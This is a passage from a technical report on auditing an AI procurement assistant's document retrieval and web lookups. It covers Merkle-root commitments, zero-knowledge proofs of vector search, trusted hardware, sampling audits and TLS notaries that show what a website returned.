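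An operator could still keep two logs, each consistent with its own past. To detect this, the auditor and the buyers need to either compare roots through a channel the operator does not control or rely on independent witnesses who sign only one root for each snapshot number.

### Deleting a passage that a root still covers

An operator must sometimes delete passages it has already committed to. A supplier's former employee may have a legal right to have their personal details erased, or a court may order the company to destroy a document. Rauber and Parsons accept that an old query may then return a different result, which will no longer match the stored hash.

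With a Merkle tree, the operator can delete a passage and keep its leaf hash. The old root and the inclusion proofs for all the other passages remain valid, but nobody can open the deleted passage again. If the hash is plain, someone could guess a short text, such as a phone number, and check the guess against it. The operator should therefore hash each passage with its own random value and delete that value along with the text. The company's lawyers would need to determine whether the law allows the remaining hash to be kept.

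The same details may also survive in the original file, the embedding, the search structure and saved search results. Deleting them from an old search structure can leave the operator unable to prove many past results. To prove a past result, the scheme from Qiu and colleagues recomputes the root of every list the search opened, using the contents of every place in the list. Once the operator erases one entry, it can no longer prove any past search that opened that list. If each search opens 64 of 8,192 lists and questions are spread evenly, that affects 1 question in 128, or about 78 of the 10,000 asked each day. In new snapshots, the operator can simply mark the place as unused and overwrite its contents.

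A dishonest operator could delete a document because it is inconvenient. Each deletion should therefore leave a public notice with the leaf's position, the date and the legal ground, signed by someone outside the team that runs the assistant. If a result hash later fails to match, the auditor can look for a notice that explains it. If there is none, the auditor should treat the mismatch as possible tampering.

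### Live search, cached search and a fixed index

The web part of the helmet question could also run on saved pages, using the cached web search that several companies now offer. In OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for agent developers, live search is the default, and a cached mode searches saved content without going online. AWS's *Web search* describes the opposite default for Amazon's Bedrock service, which answers from its own index and cache unless the customer allows outside access. Microsoft's *Web search* describes real-time results through Bing.

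The results of a cached search can change because the company that runs the cache keeps updating it. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* does not guarantee when a particular page will be refreshed, and the results may omit the time at which OpenAI saved the page. Pages may also be missing or incomplete. OpenAI advises against using this mode for audit-grade evidence of what a page contained at a given moment. An operator who uses such a service cannot commit to its index, because the operator holds no copy and may be unable to tell when the index changed.

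| | Live search | Vendor's cached search | Operator's fixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price on Thursday | $19.20 | $17.90, $19.20 or no page at all | $17.90, if saved on Monday |
| Who decides when the text changes | The site's owner | The vendor | The operator |
| Can an auditor inspect all of it beforehand? | No | No | Yes |
| What the operator can commit to | A rule, and each response once it arrives | A rule, and each response once it arrives | The full content |

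An auditor should check the live-access setting in the requests the deployed assistant sends. In OpenAI's programming interface, a developer turns off live access by setting the parameter external_web_access to false. According to OpenAI, the older preview version of the search tool ignores this parameter and behaves as if live access were on. An operator could therefore believe that its assistant uses only cached pages when it is reading the live web. The interface can also return a full list of the web addresses the model consulted, but the list does not show what text was on those pages at the time.

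To build a fixed index, the operator saves the web pages itself and puts them through the same procedure as the contracts. Researchers test agents on such frozen collections. The procurement assistant could search a nightly copy of 200 suppliers' catalogues to find who sells helmets, then open only the two cheapest offers live to confirm their prices. An auditor could inspect the catalogues in advance, and the operator would have only two live pages to record for each question.

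## Proving that a search result came from the committed index

When a buyer asks for the contract price of a helmet, the operator can send an inclusion proof with each of the eight passages the assistant retrieved. All eight proofs would still pass if the operator had skipped the best passage, say a newer contract at $17.60, and moved the others up a place. To rule this out, the operator has to prove that none of the 1,048,568 passages it did not return belonged in the top eight.

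An auditor who is allowed to hold a copy of the snapshot can check the result without such a proof by loading the saved search structure, running the query again and comparing the two lists. But the company won't give its contracts to a supplier who suspects the assistant of hiding their offers, and it may not want to give them to an outside auditor either. The supplier and any auditor without a copy need evidence they can check without seeing the index.

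### Proving that a keyword search left nothing out

Keyword search is an easier version of the problem. For each word, a search engine keeps an inverted list of the documents that contain it. *Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines* (Pang and Mouratidis, 2008) presents an integrity proof to accompany each result from an engine that uses such lists to rank documents by similarity. The proof was intended for cases where a breached server returns wrong results before anyone notices, but it also constrains a dishonest operator.

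The example below shows how committed lists can prove that nothing is missing. Each list gives one word's weight in each passage, from highest to lowest, and a passage's score is the sum of its weights.

```
helmet    no. 12: 0.9    no. 40: 0.7    no. 77: 0.4    no. 90: 0.1
price     no. 40: 0.8    no. 55: 0.5    no. 12: 0.2    no. 31: 0.1
```

The operator has published a Merkle root over each list and claims that passage 40 is the best match for "helmet price". To prove it, the operator reveals the first two entries of each list with their inclusion proofs. Passage 40 scores 1.5. Passage 12 has 0.9 for "helmet" and can have at most 0.5 for "price", because each list is sorted from highest weight to lowest, so it scores at most 1.4. Passage 55 and any passage the checker hasn't seen can score at most 1.2. Passage 40 must therefore come first, and the checker has read only half of each list.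 If the operator skipped an entry, the revealed positions would have a gap.

The argument fails if the operator left a passage out of the lists before committing to them. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) therefore has an authenticated web crawler make the commitment. This trusted program visits web pages and computes a signature over their contents. The search engine then returns a proof with each result, which users can check against the signature to confirm that the engine omitted no legitimate page. The method also works for searches that require several words at once. The size of the proof and the time to check it depend on the query and its result, not on the number or size of the pages in the collection.

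A vector search is harder to prove because every passage lies at some distance from the query, so any of them could belong in the top eight. Researchers have extended authenticated structures to vector search, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the evidence these structures produce can reveal which records the search accessed, and that it takes more work to check as it grows. They instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the index and stays small.

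### Searching by cluster and by graph

Vector search engines commonly use one of two methods to avoid scoring every passage, and each produces a different kind of error. An IVF (inverted-file) search opens only the lists with the nearest centroids, so it can miss a close passage in another list. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with centroids at 0 and 10. A query at 4.8 is closer to 0, so a search that opens one list might return a passage at 3.9. It would miss a closer passage at 5.2, which is in the other list.

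Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) links each embedding to others nearby to form a layered graph. The bottom layer contains every embedding, and each higher layer contains a small fraction of the one below. A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current point, it drops down a layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a set of the best candidates found so far, typically a few dozen, and explores the neighbours of the nearest unexplored candidate. It stops when that candidate is farther from the query than everything in the set.

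A graph search can correct its course as it goes, while an IVF search chooses its lists once and can't reach anything outside them. This flexibility makes graph search harder to prove, but according to *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), it is also why graph search finds the true nearest neighbour more often.

### Why a branch costs so much in a proof

To prove a computation in zero knowledge, the operator expresses it as a set of equations, called a circuit, in whole numbers modulo a large prime. The operator then shows that it knows private values that satisfy all the equations. The circuit has to be the same for every query, so it can't skip steps that a particular query doesn't need.

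Take a program that returns either x₀ or x₁, depending on a condition. Qiu and colleagues write this with a private number b and two equations:

b(b − 1) = 0  and  y = (1 − b)x₀ + b·x₁

The first forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second makes y equal to the chosen value. An ordinary program would compute only the value it needs, but the circuit computes both. If a loop usually ends after 20 rounds but occasionally takes 60, the circuit must include all 60. Reading one entry from a table of 256 can mean going through every entry. Even comparing two numbers to see which is smaller takes a lot of work, because the circuit has to break their difference into bits.

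Proving time also rises in jumps as the circuit grows, because the proof system rounds the circuit's size up to the next power of two. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, going from 1,024 lists to 2,048 made the circuit about a third larger, which pushed it past a power of two and doubled the proving time from 6.4 to 12.9 seconds.

Scoring all of the assistant's passages in a circuit would require about 403 million squared differences, one for each of the 384 numbers in each passage's embedding. Qiu and colleagues consider a full scan impractical, so they prove an IVF search instead.

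### The five steps of V3DB

In V3DB, the system that Qiu and colleagues built, every list has the same number of places, some of them empty, so every search has the same shape. With 8,192 lists of 256 places each, and 64 lists opened per query, a search goes as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the query to all 8,192 centroids.
2. Choose the 64 nearest lists.
3. For each chosen list, compute eight tables of 256 partial distances, one table for each part of the compressed codes.
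4. For each of the 16,384 places in those lists, look up eight partial distances and add them. Give each empty place a distance larger than any real one.
5. Return the passages with the smallest distances.

The published commitment consists of a Merkle root over the lists and their centroids, and a hash of the codebooks. The circuit recomputes the codebook hash so the operator can't alter the partial distances. It recomputes the top of the tree from all the centroids so the operator can't move a centroid to steer the search away from an inconvenient list. It also recomputes the root of each opened list from all 256 places so the operator can't drop a passage. The circuit uses the Poseidon hash function, which suits such circuits, so a manifest that otherwise lists SHA-256 roots needs a separate entry for this root.

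Steps 2 and 5 involve sorting, which would require most of the comparisons. In V3DB, the operator sorts the list outside the circuit, and the circuit only checks the result. Suppose four passages have distances 9, 4, 7 and 2, and the search should return the best two. The operator submits 2, 4, 7, 9. To check that these are the same four numbers, the circuit subtracts each number in both lists from a random value α and multiplies the results for each list. With α = 20, the original list gives 11·16·13·18 = 41,184, and the sorted list has the same factors in a different order. If the operator had changed the 2 to a 10 to push that passage out of the top two, the submitted list's product would have been 22,880.

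The proof system derives α from values the operator has already committed to, so the operator can't choose an α that lets a false list pass. Two different lists of 16,384 numbers can agree for fewer than 16,384 values of α. If there are 2^64 possible values, a false list has less than a 1 in 2^50 chance of passing. In practice each entry combines a passage with its distance, so the operator can't swap distances between passages either.

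Three comparisons finish the check in the example by showing that 2 is no larger than 4 and that neither 7 nor 9 is smaller than 4. The order of the rejected passages doesn't matter. V3DB needs 16,383 comparisons to select eight passages from 16,384 places, while sorting the top eight inside the circuit by repeated passes would take about 131,000.

Step 4 uses a similar technique for its table lookups. Suppose the table contains 5, 6 and 8, and the search used 5, 5 and 8. The operator sorts the used values and lines up the table's entries beside them, in the order 5, 6, 8. The circuit checks that each used value either repeats the one before it or equals the table entry beside it. An invented 7 would fail because it isn't in the table and there is no earlier 7 for it to repeat.

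These changes matter most for large searches. Qiu and colleagues cut proving time from 527 to 24 seconds and memory from 747 to 447 GiB on an index with 65,536 places, the largest that a conventional circuit could handle on their server. The new design was slightly slower on a very small index, where there was little to sort.

### A correct proof of an imperfect search

V3DB's proofs show that the operator followed the published search procedure, but that procedure often doesn't return the nearest passage first. On SIFT1M, a standard test set of a million 128-dimensional image descriptors, the true nearest neighbour came first for only 33% of queries when the index had 8,192 lists and 29% when it had 1,024. The results for the other queries could still have had valid proofs.

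Most of this loss comes from the search method, since an ordinary IVF search with the same settings and compressed codes did no better. Qiu and colleagues reported higher figures, 50% and 45%, in their March 2026 preprint, so comparisons based on the preprint make V3DB look more accurate than those based on the published version.

An operator who chooses V3DB must therefore decide how much accuracy to give up for faster proofs. On SIFT1M, a proof took 29.2 seconds with 8,192 lists and 6.4 seconds with 1,024. Qiu and colleagues also tested a collection of 8.8 million text passages, using 384-number embeddings like the assistant's. With the more accurate settings, they estimated that each proof would take 126 seconds, and the relevant passage appeared in the top ten results for 36% of questions.

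### One candidate set instead of two queues

In the bottom layer of an HNSW graph, an ordinary search keeps a set of the best candidates found so far, a queue of points still to explore and a record of every point it has seen. It considers neighbours one at a time, and accepting one may remove another from the set and change the threshold for accepting the next. A direct translation into a circuit would have to reproduce each of these decisions.

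Avramov and colleagues prove that the search does not need the queue. In their example, the set has room for two candidates and holds points at distances 5 and 8, and the next neighbours are at 3, 7 and 9. If the search considers 3 first, it drops 8 and then rejects 7. If it considers 7 first, it replaces 8 with 7, then drops 7 when it reaches 3. The set ends up as {3, 5} either way, but in the second case 7 is still in the queue. The leftover 7 does not change the result, because the search explores nearer points first and stops before reaching it.

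Atlas can therefore add all the neighbours at once, sort them together with the current candidates and keep the nearest. It replaces the queue with a flag on each candidate that records whether the search has explored it. The circuit checks each round much as V3DB checks a sort. It confirms that the kept and discarded points together match the old candidates and new neighbours, and that no discarded point is closer to the query than any kept one. Atlas also merges the upper layers into a single graph by adding a link from each point to its copy one layer below.

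The number of search steps still varies by query, so the operator sets a limit, such as 6 steps in the upper layers and 26 in the bottom layer for SIFT1M. A search that reaches the limit returns the best candidates it has. When Avramov and colleagues set the limits so that 95% of searches could finish, the share of queries with the true nearest neighbour in first place stayed within 0.8 percentage points of that of an ordinary HNSW search on the integer test sets.

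The operator also flags points the search has already visited, so that none is added twice. A dishonest operator could flag the cheaper contract the first time it appears, which would keep it out of the results. Atlas therefore requires proof that every flagged point appeared in an earlier step. It also checks that no point counts as new more than once, so the operator can't add duplicates.

Finally, the circuit has to check that each link and embedding the search used is in the committed index. Many lookup methods would go through the entire index for this. Atlas uses one called cq, which compares two sums of fractions. For the used entries 5, 5 and 8 and the table 5, 6 and 8, with a random value γ, the sums are

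1/(γ+5) + 1/(γ+5) + 1/(γ+8) = 2/(γ+5) + 0/(γ+6) + 1/(γ+8)

The numerators on the right count how often the search used each table entry. In an index of a million embeddings, nearly all of these counts are zero. The operator processes the table once in advance, and each proof then only has to handle the entries with non-zero counts. Going from one million to 100 million vectors raised the proving time only from 0.80 to 1.98 seconds, and part of that increase came from the wider search that the larger index needed.

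### Comparing the proving times

Other systems from 2026 also prove searches over a committed index. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses an IVF index and replaces the check of the sorting process with a protocol that takes less computation. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves HNSW searches with the layers and queues intact. According to Avramov and colleagues, this approach reveals how many steps the search took in each layer.

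In *VERIF*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a protocol for proving the results of an IVF-Flat search, which stores full embeddings instead of compressed codes and computes an exact score for every passage in the lists it opens. The protocol expresses the selection of the best passages as statements about inner products, so the operator doesn't have to commit to each score. Compared with a general-purpose circuit for the same search, it was up to 86.5 times as fast and used up to 99.1% less peak memory.

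The table shows headline figures. A dash means that a figure is not among them. Recall is the share of queries for which the true nearest neighbour came first.

| System | Index type | Size | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | Recall | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, Qiu and colleagues | IVF with compressed codes | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 29.2 s or 6.4 s | 11 ms, on a smaller index | 249 kB, on a smaller index | 33% or 29% | 256 cores, 1 TiB of memory |
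| VeriRAG, Lin and colleagues | IVF with compressed codes | 37 GB of data | 96 s | 3 s | – | – | 24 cores |
| zkRAG, Jiang and colleagues | HNSW | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50 s | – | – | – | One thread |
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | HNSW | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.80 s | 40 ms | 16.5 kB | Over 90% | 96 cores, 768 GB of memory |
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | HNSW | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 1.98 s | 70 ms | 16.5 kB | Over 90% | 96 cores, 768 GB of memory |
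| VERIF, Zhang and colleagues | IVF-Flat | 32 million SIFT vectors; 8 million vectors of 768 numbers | 5.90 s; 11.57 s | 0.62 to 1.48 s | – | – | – |

The figures are not directly comparable. Atlas appears about 60 times as fast as zkRAG, but Atlas ran on a 96-core machine and zkRAG on a single processor thread. When Avramov and colleagues ran Atlas on one thread of a similar processor, with the settings from one of zkRAG's published tests, it took 18.6 seconds to zkRAG's 51.5, making it about 2.8 times as fast. V3DB's verification time and proof size come from the index with 65,536 places, but its proving times come from SIFT1M.

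Most of these tests also use vectors of 128 numbers, but text embeddings are usually longer. Atlas needed 36.7 seconds and a 75.5 kB proof for a million image descriptors of 960 numbers each. Storing each of those numbers in 8 bits reduced its recall by up to 5.2 percentage points.

Avramov and colleagues also tested a full question-answering system with text embeddings. They scored its answers by F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. At its best setting, the system scored 73.6 on a standard set of questions and took 13.3 seconds per proof. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut the proof time to 4.3 seconds and lowered F1 by 3.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the question set. At a faster setting, the system scored 60.3 and took 2.5 seconds per proof, while VeriRAG scored 46.9 and took 6.6 seconds on similar hardware. This suggests that better retrieval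 doesn't require slower proofs, although the comparison comes from the team that built Atlas.

Proving every answer with V3DB is still impractical. At 29.2 seconds per proof, its 256-core server would need 81 hours to produce proofs for one day's 10,000 questions. Atlas would need a little over two hours at its SIFT1M speed, but about 37 hours at the 13.3 seconds per proof it took with text embeddings.

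### What the operator must recompute when the index changes

A fast proof is of little use for a changing collection if each new snapshot takes hours to prepare. V3DB needs a full rebuild after every update. For the 8.8 million text passages, this took 59 minutes with the more accurate settings and 11 minutes with the faster ones. An ordinary structure took 16 minutes with the more accurate settings.

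Atlas moves even more work into preparation. Avramov and colleagues process the tables once, when they build the index, and use a graphics processor to speed this up. The precomputed data for each entry depends on the whole table, so changing one embedding affects the data for every entry. Adding a contract also changes the links of nearby points in the graph. Atlas is therefore best suited to an index that stays fixed over many queries. An operator who wants hourly snapshots should time the preparation first.

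VeriRAG, zkRAG and VERIF also prove results against a committed index, so any change to the index requires at least a new commitment. The proving times in the table don't include the time this takes.

Keeping up to 2,400 new passages in a daytime supplement avoids frequent rebuilds of the main index. A circuit can compute the exact distance to every passage in the supplement, which takes less than a third as many distance calculations as V3DB already does for its 8,192 centroids. The proof must also cover merging the two result lists and removing passages that are no longer current. Otherwise the operator could run both searches correctly and still drop a new contract when combining the results.

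### What a valid proof does not cover

The proof starts from an embedding, so it doesn't show that the embedding came from the buyer's question. If the buyer asks about safety helmets and the operator embeds a question about safety gloves, the search will return passages about gloves with a valid proof. V3DB treats the embedding as public, so anyone who has the embedding model can recompute it from the question. If the embedding model is secret, the operator needs a second proof that it computed the embedding correctly. A correct search also doesn't guarantee that the language model received the passages, so a further proof could cover the model's answer.

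The proof also doesn't show that the index's graph links points that are really close to each other, which Avramov and colleagues treat as a separate problem. A dishonest operator could build a graph with no links leading to the rival's contract. The contract would be in the snapshot and have a valid inclusion proof, but no search would reach it. The colleague who filed the contract can test for this by searching for its exact wording and checking that it comes first. An auditor can do the same with a random sample of passages, although a sample will probably miss one targeted document.

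V3DB and Atlas convert embeddings to whole numbers because circuits handle decimals inefficiently. The deployed assistant should search with the same whole numbers and limits. If it searches with the original embeddings and only the proofs use the converted ones, small differences will occasionally change the top eight results, and an honest operator will then be unable to prove what its search returned.

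A proof doesn't establish that a contract is genuine or that its price is correct. It also applies to whichever root the operator used, so the checker still needs to know which snapshot was current. The proof covers only the index, and the rival's live price of $19.20 was never in the snapshot, so evidence for that price has to come from the web session.

### Trusted hardware and encrypted search

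The operator can instead show that a search ran correctly by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor signs a statement that identifies the program running there. Avramov and colleagues mention Onyx, a system that runs vector search in such an environment. The program can branch and loop freely, so the operator doesn't have to redesign the search as a circuit. The program could also include the embedding model, and the signed statement would then also cover the conversion of the question into the query.

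The checker must then trust the processor's manufacturer and the service that confirms its signatures, and assume that nobody can extract or influence the protected data through side channels such as timing or power use. The attestation identifies the program but not necessarily its data, so the program should check the index against the published root and include that root in its signed output.

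The two approaches also differ in timing. Qiu and colleagues note that protected hardware has to run for every query, whether or not anyone later asks for evidence. With a zero-knowledge system, an operator can answer with an ordinary search and produce a proof weeks later, if it still has the snapshot and the query. That may save a lot of computing for an assistant that handles 10,000 questions a day and faces a few disputes. Hardware is more natural if every answer needs evidence at once.

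All the proof systems in the table let the operator see the query. This may be a problem if an outside firm runs the search and a buyer's questions reveal a planned purchase. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides the query by splitting the work between two servers. The index puts similar embeddings into the same buckets, and the search ranks passages by how often they appear in the query's buckets, without computing distances. The client can confirm the result with one hash check against the published Merkle root, and a search over about a million items takes seconds.

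Hiding the query also makes it harder for an operator to manipulate the answers to particular questions. But the privacy depends on the two servers not working together, so a company that runs both would gain little from it.

### Checking a random sample of answers

If proofs are too slow for every answer, an auditor can demand them for a random sample. Suppose the operator has manipulated 1% of the day's results. Each random challenge has a 99% chance of missing them, so n independent challenges all miss with probability 0.99^n. The auditor wants this to be at most 5%:

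n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

299 challenges would catch at least one manipulated result with 95% probability. Answering them would take the operator 2.4 hours at V3DB's 29.2 seconds per proof, or about four minutes at Atlas's 0.80 seconds.

The calculation holds only if the operator committed to its answers before learning which ones the auditor would pick. Otherwise, the operator could run an honest search for only those 299. Each evening, the operator should publish a Merkle root of the day's log, which records the question, query embedding, snapshot number and eight passages for every answer. The auditor then draws the sample in a way the operator can't predict or influence. Buyers should also check that the log matches what they received, because the operator could log honest results and show buyers different ones.

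The auditor must count a refusal to produce a proof as a failure. V3DB can expose a wrong result only if the operator produces a proof, and the mathematics can't force the operator to produce one. If 100 of 10,000 results are manipulated, the auditor's sample will contain about three of them on average. If refusals had no consequences, the operator could blame a crashed server for the missing proofs and pass the audit.

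Lawful deletions complicate this rule. Erasing a single passage from an old V3DB snapshot can make about 78 of a day's results impossible to prove, and the sample would include about two of them. The auditor expects to find a similar number of manipulated results, so a dishonest operator could blame deletions for proofs it can't produce. The auditor should accept a missing proof only if a public deletion notice names a passage in one of the lists that the search opened. If the operator reveals the centroids, the auditor can identify those lists from the query embedding.

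Rarer manipulation takes longer to find. If the operator alters 10 results a day, 299 challenges a day have a 26% chance of catching one on a single day and about a 95% chance over ten days. If it alters only one answer, for the buyer with the largest order, the chance of catching it is 3%. Buyers therefore also need the right to demand a proof of their own results.

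## Getting evidence of what a website or tool returned

On Thursday the procurement assistant told a buyer that the rival charges $19.20 per helmet. Suppose the rival later insists that its page showed $17.90. The operator can produce its saved copy of the page and the hash it published that evening, but it could have forged the copy before hashing it. The operator needs evidence that the rival's server sent that page, and an ordinary web connection doesn't provide any.

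### Why a saved response proves nothing to others

Websites and online tools usually send their responses over HTTPS, which protects them with a protocol called TLS. A TLS session begins with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a digital signature and the two sides agree on secret session keys. After that, they use only these shared keys. The sender encrypts the data and attaches an authentication tag, a short number computed from the data and a key. The receiver recomputes the tag, and a mismatch means someone altered the data on the way.

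In a toy version, the session key is the pair (7, 20), and the tag for a price of m cents is the remainder after dividing 7m + 20 by 101. The rival's server sends a price of 1920 cents with the tag 27. The operator recomputes the tag and knows that the price came from the server, because only the two of them have the key. But the operator can also use the key to forge a record. It can change the price in its saved copy to 2150, compute the matching tag, 21, and give both to an auditor along with the key. Every check the auditor can run will pass. Longer tags don't help, because the operator computes the false tag instead of guessing it.

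The server's signature in the handshake covers none of the data that follows. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) identified this as the main obstacle to proving where web data came from.

Most current remedies derive from two systems, Town Crier and DECO, according to *πCreds* (2026). *Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) used trusted hardware to fetch the data, and DECO replaced the hardware with cryptography. Neither requires changes to the website. TLSNotary, an open-source project now developed by the research group PSE, is older than DECO, but its early version worked only with outdated versions of TLS. Companies now sell many such systems as "zkTLS", where "zk" stands for zero-knowledge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the name a misnomer for the hardware-based systems because they contain no zero-knowledge proofs.

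### A notary that holds part of the key

A notary is a third party that takes part in the web connection and signs a statement about what the two sides exchanged. In DECO and in TLSNotary's original mode, the operator and the notary act together as the client. They use multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to each other. The operator and the notary each end the handshake with a share of the session key.

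In the toy version, the operator holds (3, 12) and the notary holds (4, 8), which add up to (7, 20). Neither can compute a tag alone, so they must produce the request's tag together. The server answers with the price 1920 and the tag 27. The operator commits to this answer and only then receives the notary's share. It can now check the tag but can no longer substitute another price. To commit to 2150 instead, the operator would have had to guess the tag, with a 1 in 101 chance of success here and a negligible chance with real 128-bit tags.

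The website's response is encrypted, so the notary never reads it. The notary signs an attestation that contains a commitment to the exchange. The operator can later show an auditor part of the response while keeping passwords or account details hidden, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that this part matches the commitment.

An operator can mislead the auditor by showing only part of a page. If the rival lists a standard helmet at $19.20 and a premium one at $31.00, the operator could reveal only "$31.00", which is genuine text from the page, and pass it off as the standard helmet's price. DECO therefore makes the operator prove that the text comes from the right place in the page's structure, such as the price field of the standard helmet. The auditor should also control the request. In DECO, the party checking the data supplies a template for the query, and the operator fills in only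 the secret parts.

The website doesn't have to cooperate, and in MPC mode it can't tell that a notary is involved. Zhang, Maram and colleagues consider this an advantage, because if the website's help were necessary, it could decide which data people may take elsewhere. They also acknowledge that exporting data without a site's approval raises legal questions, so the operator should check the rival's terms of use.

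In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), MPC mode took 3.6 seconds on a simulated fibre connection and 14.5 seconds on cable for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. On slow connections, most of the time is spent sending the notary about 30 MB of preparatory data before the handshake begins. If each of the assistant's 10,000 daily questions needed one such page, the operator would upload about 300 GB a day.

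The operator also needs to check which versions of TLS a site accepts. PSE lists full support for TLS 1.3, the current version, as paused. It plans a production-ready release of TLSNotary for the second half of 2026.

### A notary that relays the traffic

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode*, published in April 2026, describes a faster alternative. The operator performs a normal handshake and holds the whole session key, but all traffic passes through the notary. The notary can't read the encrypted data, but it keeps a copy. The operator can no longer alter the response, because the notary received it first.

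The operator still has to show what the encrypted data contains. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret from which both sides derived the session keys, and that these keys are consistent with the closing handshake messages the notary recorded. The operator therefore can't substitute other keys that would decrypt the same data to a different price. The notary then recomputes the server's tag on every piece of the response and compares it with the tag it saw.

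In the same benchmarks, proxy mode took 1.0 second on fibre and 1.6 seconds on cable. Its advantage over MPC mode shrinks when the parties are far apart. With a 200-millisecond round trip, proxy mode took 6.2 seconds and MPC mode took 13.3 seconds.

This faster method requires the extra assumption that the operator does not control the route between the website and the notary. The operator knows the whole session key, so if it controlled that route, it could rewrite the response. It might gain control by tampering with DNS, which translates website names into addresses, or BGP, which directs traffic between networks. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) lists the same assumption. Xie works at Primus Labs, which offers both modes and had recorded 360,000 successful attestations by then.

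In proxy mode, the website also sees the notary's address instead of the operator's. Many sites block data centre addresses to keep out bots. A notary can get around the block by routing through a home connection, but this adds another intermediary to trust. TLSNotary keeps MPC as the default, according to its documentation, *Proxy Mode*. The operator could reasonably use proxy mode to compare helmet prices and MPC mode for a disputed tender.

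### A proxy in trusted hardware

In Town Crier, a program inside a trusted execution environment connects to the website and fetches the page, and the hardware attests which program did so. The operator never holds the session key, so it can't forge the response. Grigor and colleagues tested a proxy of this kind with several language-model services and found that calls took at most about 20% longer than direct ones.

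The program sees everything in plain text, including any password in the request. Those secrets leak if someone breaks the hardware's protection, and researchers have demonstrated a number of attacks on such hardware. Zhang, Maram and colleagues note that using several protected environments makes it harder to pass off a false response but doesn't improve secrecy, because breaking one environment is enough to expose the data. Such leaks matter little when the request is for a public exchange rate. One advantage of trusted hardware over the notaries is that a single attestation can cover both fetching the data and running a model on it, as *πCreds* describes.

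Notaries and hardware proxies both provide evidence about a single TLS connection. Many tools sit behind a gateway that builds the request and passes on the answer. The attestation then identifies the gateway but is not evidence of what the server behind it returned. If the operator runs the gateway, the operator has proved only what it sent to itself, so the auditor should check who controls the domain in the attestation.

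This is a practical problem for agents that send their calls through a routing service. *TrustedARI* (2026) found that existing notary schemes either let the router see the plain text, can't build the queries the router needs, or require proofs about so much of the exchange that they are impractical.

### Signatures by the website itself

A website can sign each response with a private key, and the signature remains valid after the response passes through a gateway. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, even years later and without a notary. The operator doesn't have the private key, so it can't forge a response. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, sets out the internet standard for doing this.

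Under the standard, the server chooses which parts of a message to sign, so an auditor has to check which parts it signed. To cover the body of the response, the server must put a hash of the body in a header called Content-Digest and sign that header. The server can also sign parts of the request, which the operator then has to save because the response doesn't repeat them.

In one of the standard's examples, the server leaves the query out of the signature because it is considered irrelevant. This would be a serious gap for the currency service, because if the signed response contained only the number 0.91, the operator could request the dollar's rate in another currency and present the answer as the rate in euros.

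The standard also calls tags made with a shared key "signatures". A client that holds the key can forge these tags, just as it can forge a TLS session, so the auditor should accept only signatures made with a private key.

Signing takes little computation, but the website has to set it up, and the rival has no reason to do so for a competitor's customer. An earlier proposal, TLS-N, would have added signatures to TLS itself, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that websites would have had to upgrade. The operator has more leverage over a currency provider it pays, and can require signed responses in the contract.

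When Google was preparing to add signed exchanges to Chrome, Ueno (2019) explained in *Intent to Ship* that they let a site sign a document so that browsers treat it as coming from that site even if another server delivered it. Such documents would have given auditors ready-made evidence, but few sites adopted the format. Cloudflare (2026) disabled it in October 2025 and has since ended support. In *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026), Google Trust Services announced that it will stop issuing the certificates that sites need for it.

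The table compares the methods for someone who was absent when the assistant fetched the page. All of them also depend on the website sending its normal response.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Who can read the response besides the operator | Must the website cooperate? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notary in MPC mode | The notary | Nobody | No | 3.6 s on fibre, 14.5 s on cable, 30 MB of uploads |
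| Notary in proxy mode | The notary, and the network between it and the website | Nobody | No, but it may block the notary | 1.0 s on fibre, 1.6 s on cable |
| Proxy in trusted hardware | The hardware's manufacturer and the proxy program | The program, and anyone who breaks the hardware | No, but it may block the proxy | Up to about 20% more time than a direct call |
| Website's own signature | The website, to keep its private key safe | Nobody | Yes | Little computing, but the website must set it up |

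### The witness has to be present

An operator can't wait for a dispute before bringing in a notary. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, published in June 2026, compares a session that the client ran alone to a screenshot. A notary can't verify such a session afterwards, because nothing in the record distinguishes a genuine transcript from a forged one. An operator that starts using a notary in June will never have notarized evidence for its March answers. The notary must also be online whenever the assistant fetches something, so the operator has to decide what happens when it is offline. If the assistant silently falls back on an ordinary connection, the operator could avoid the notary by claiming an outage.

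Only the notary can be fully convinced by the evidence, because a notary that colluded with the operator could help invent an entire session and sign a normal-looking attestation. An auditor who acts as the notary knows that this didn't happen, but everyone else has to trust the notary. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an excerpt matches the session the notary signed for, while hiding the rest of the page, but they can't show that the session took place.

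In the helmet dispute, an operator that ran its own notary would have no evidence to offer the rival. If the auditor runs the notary, the rival has to trust the auditor. Xie recommends running the notary in trusted hardware to make collusion harder. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, using trusted hardware increased the total time of a 32-message session by only about 12%.

### Requiring three of five notaries

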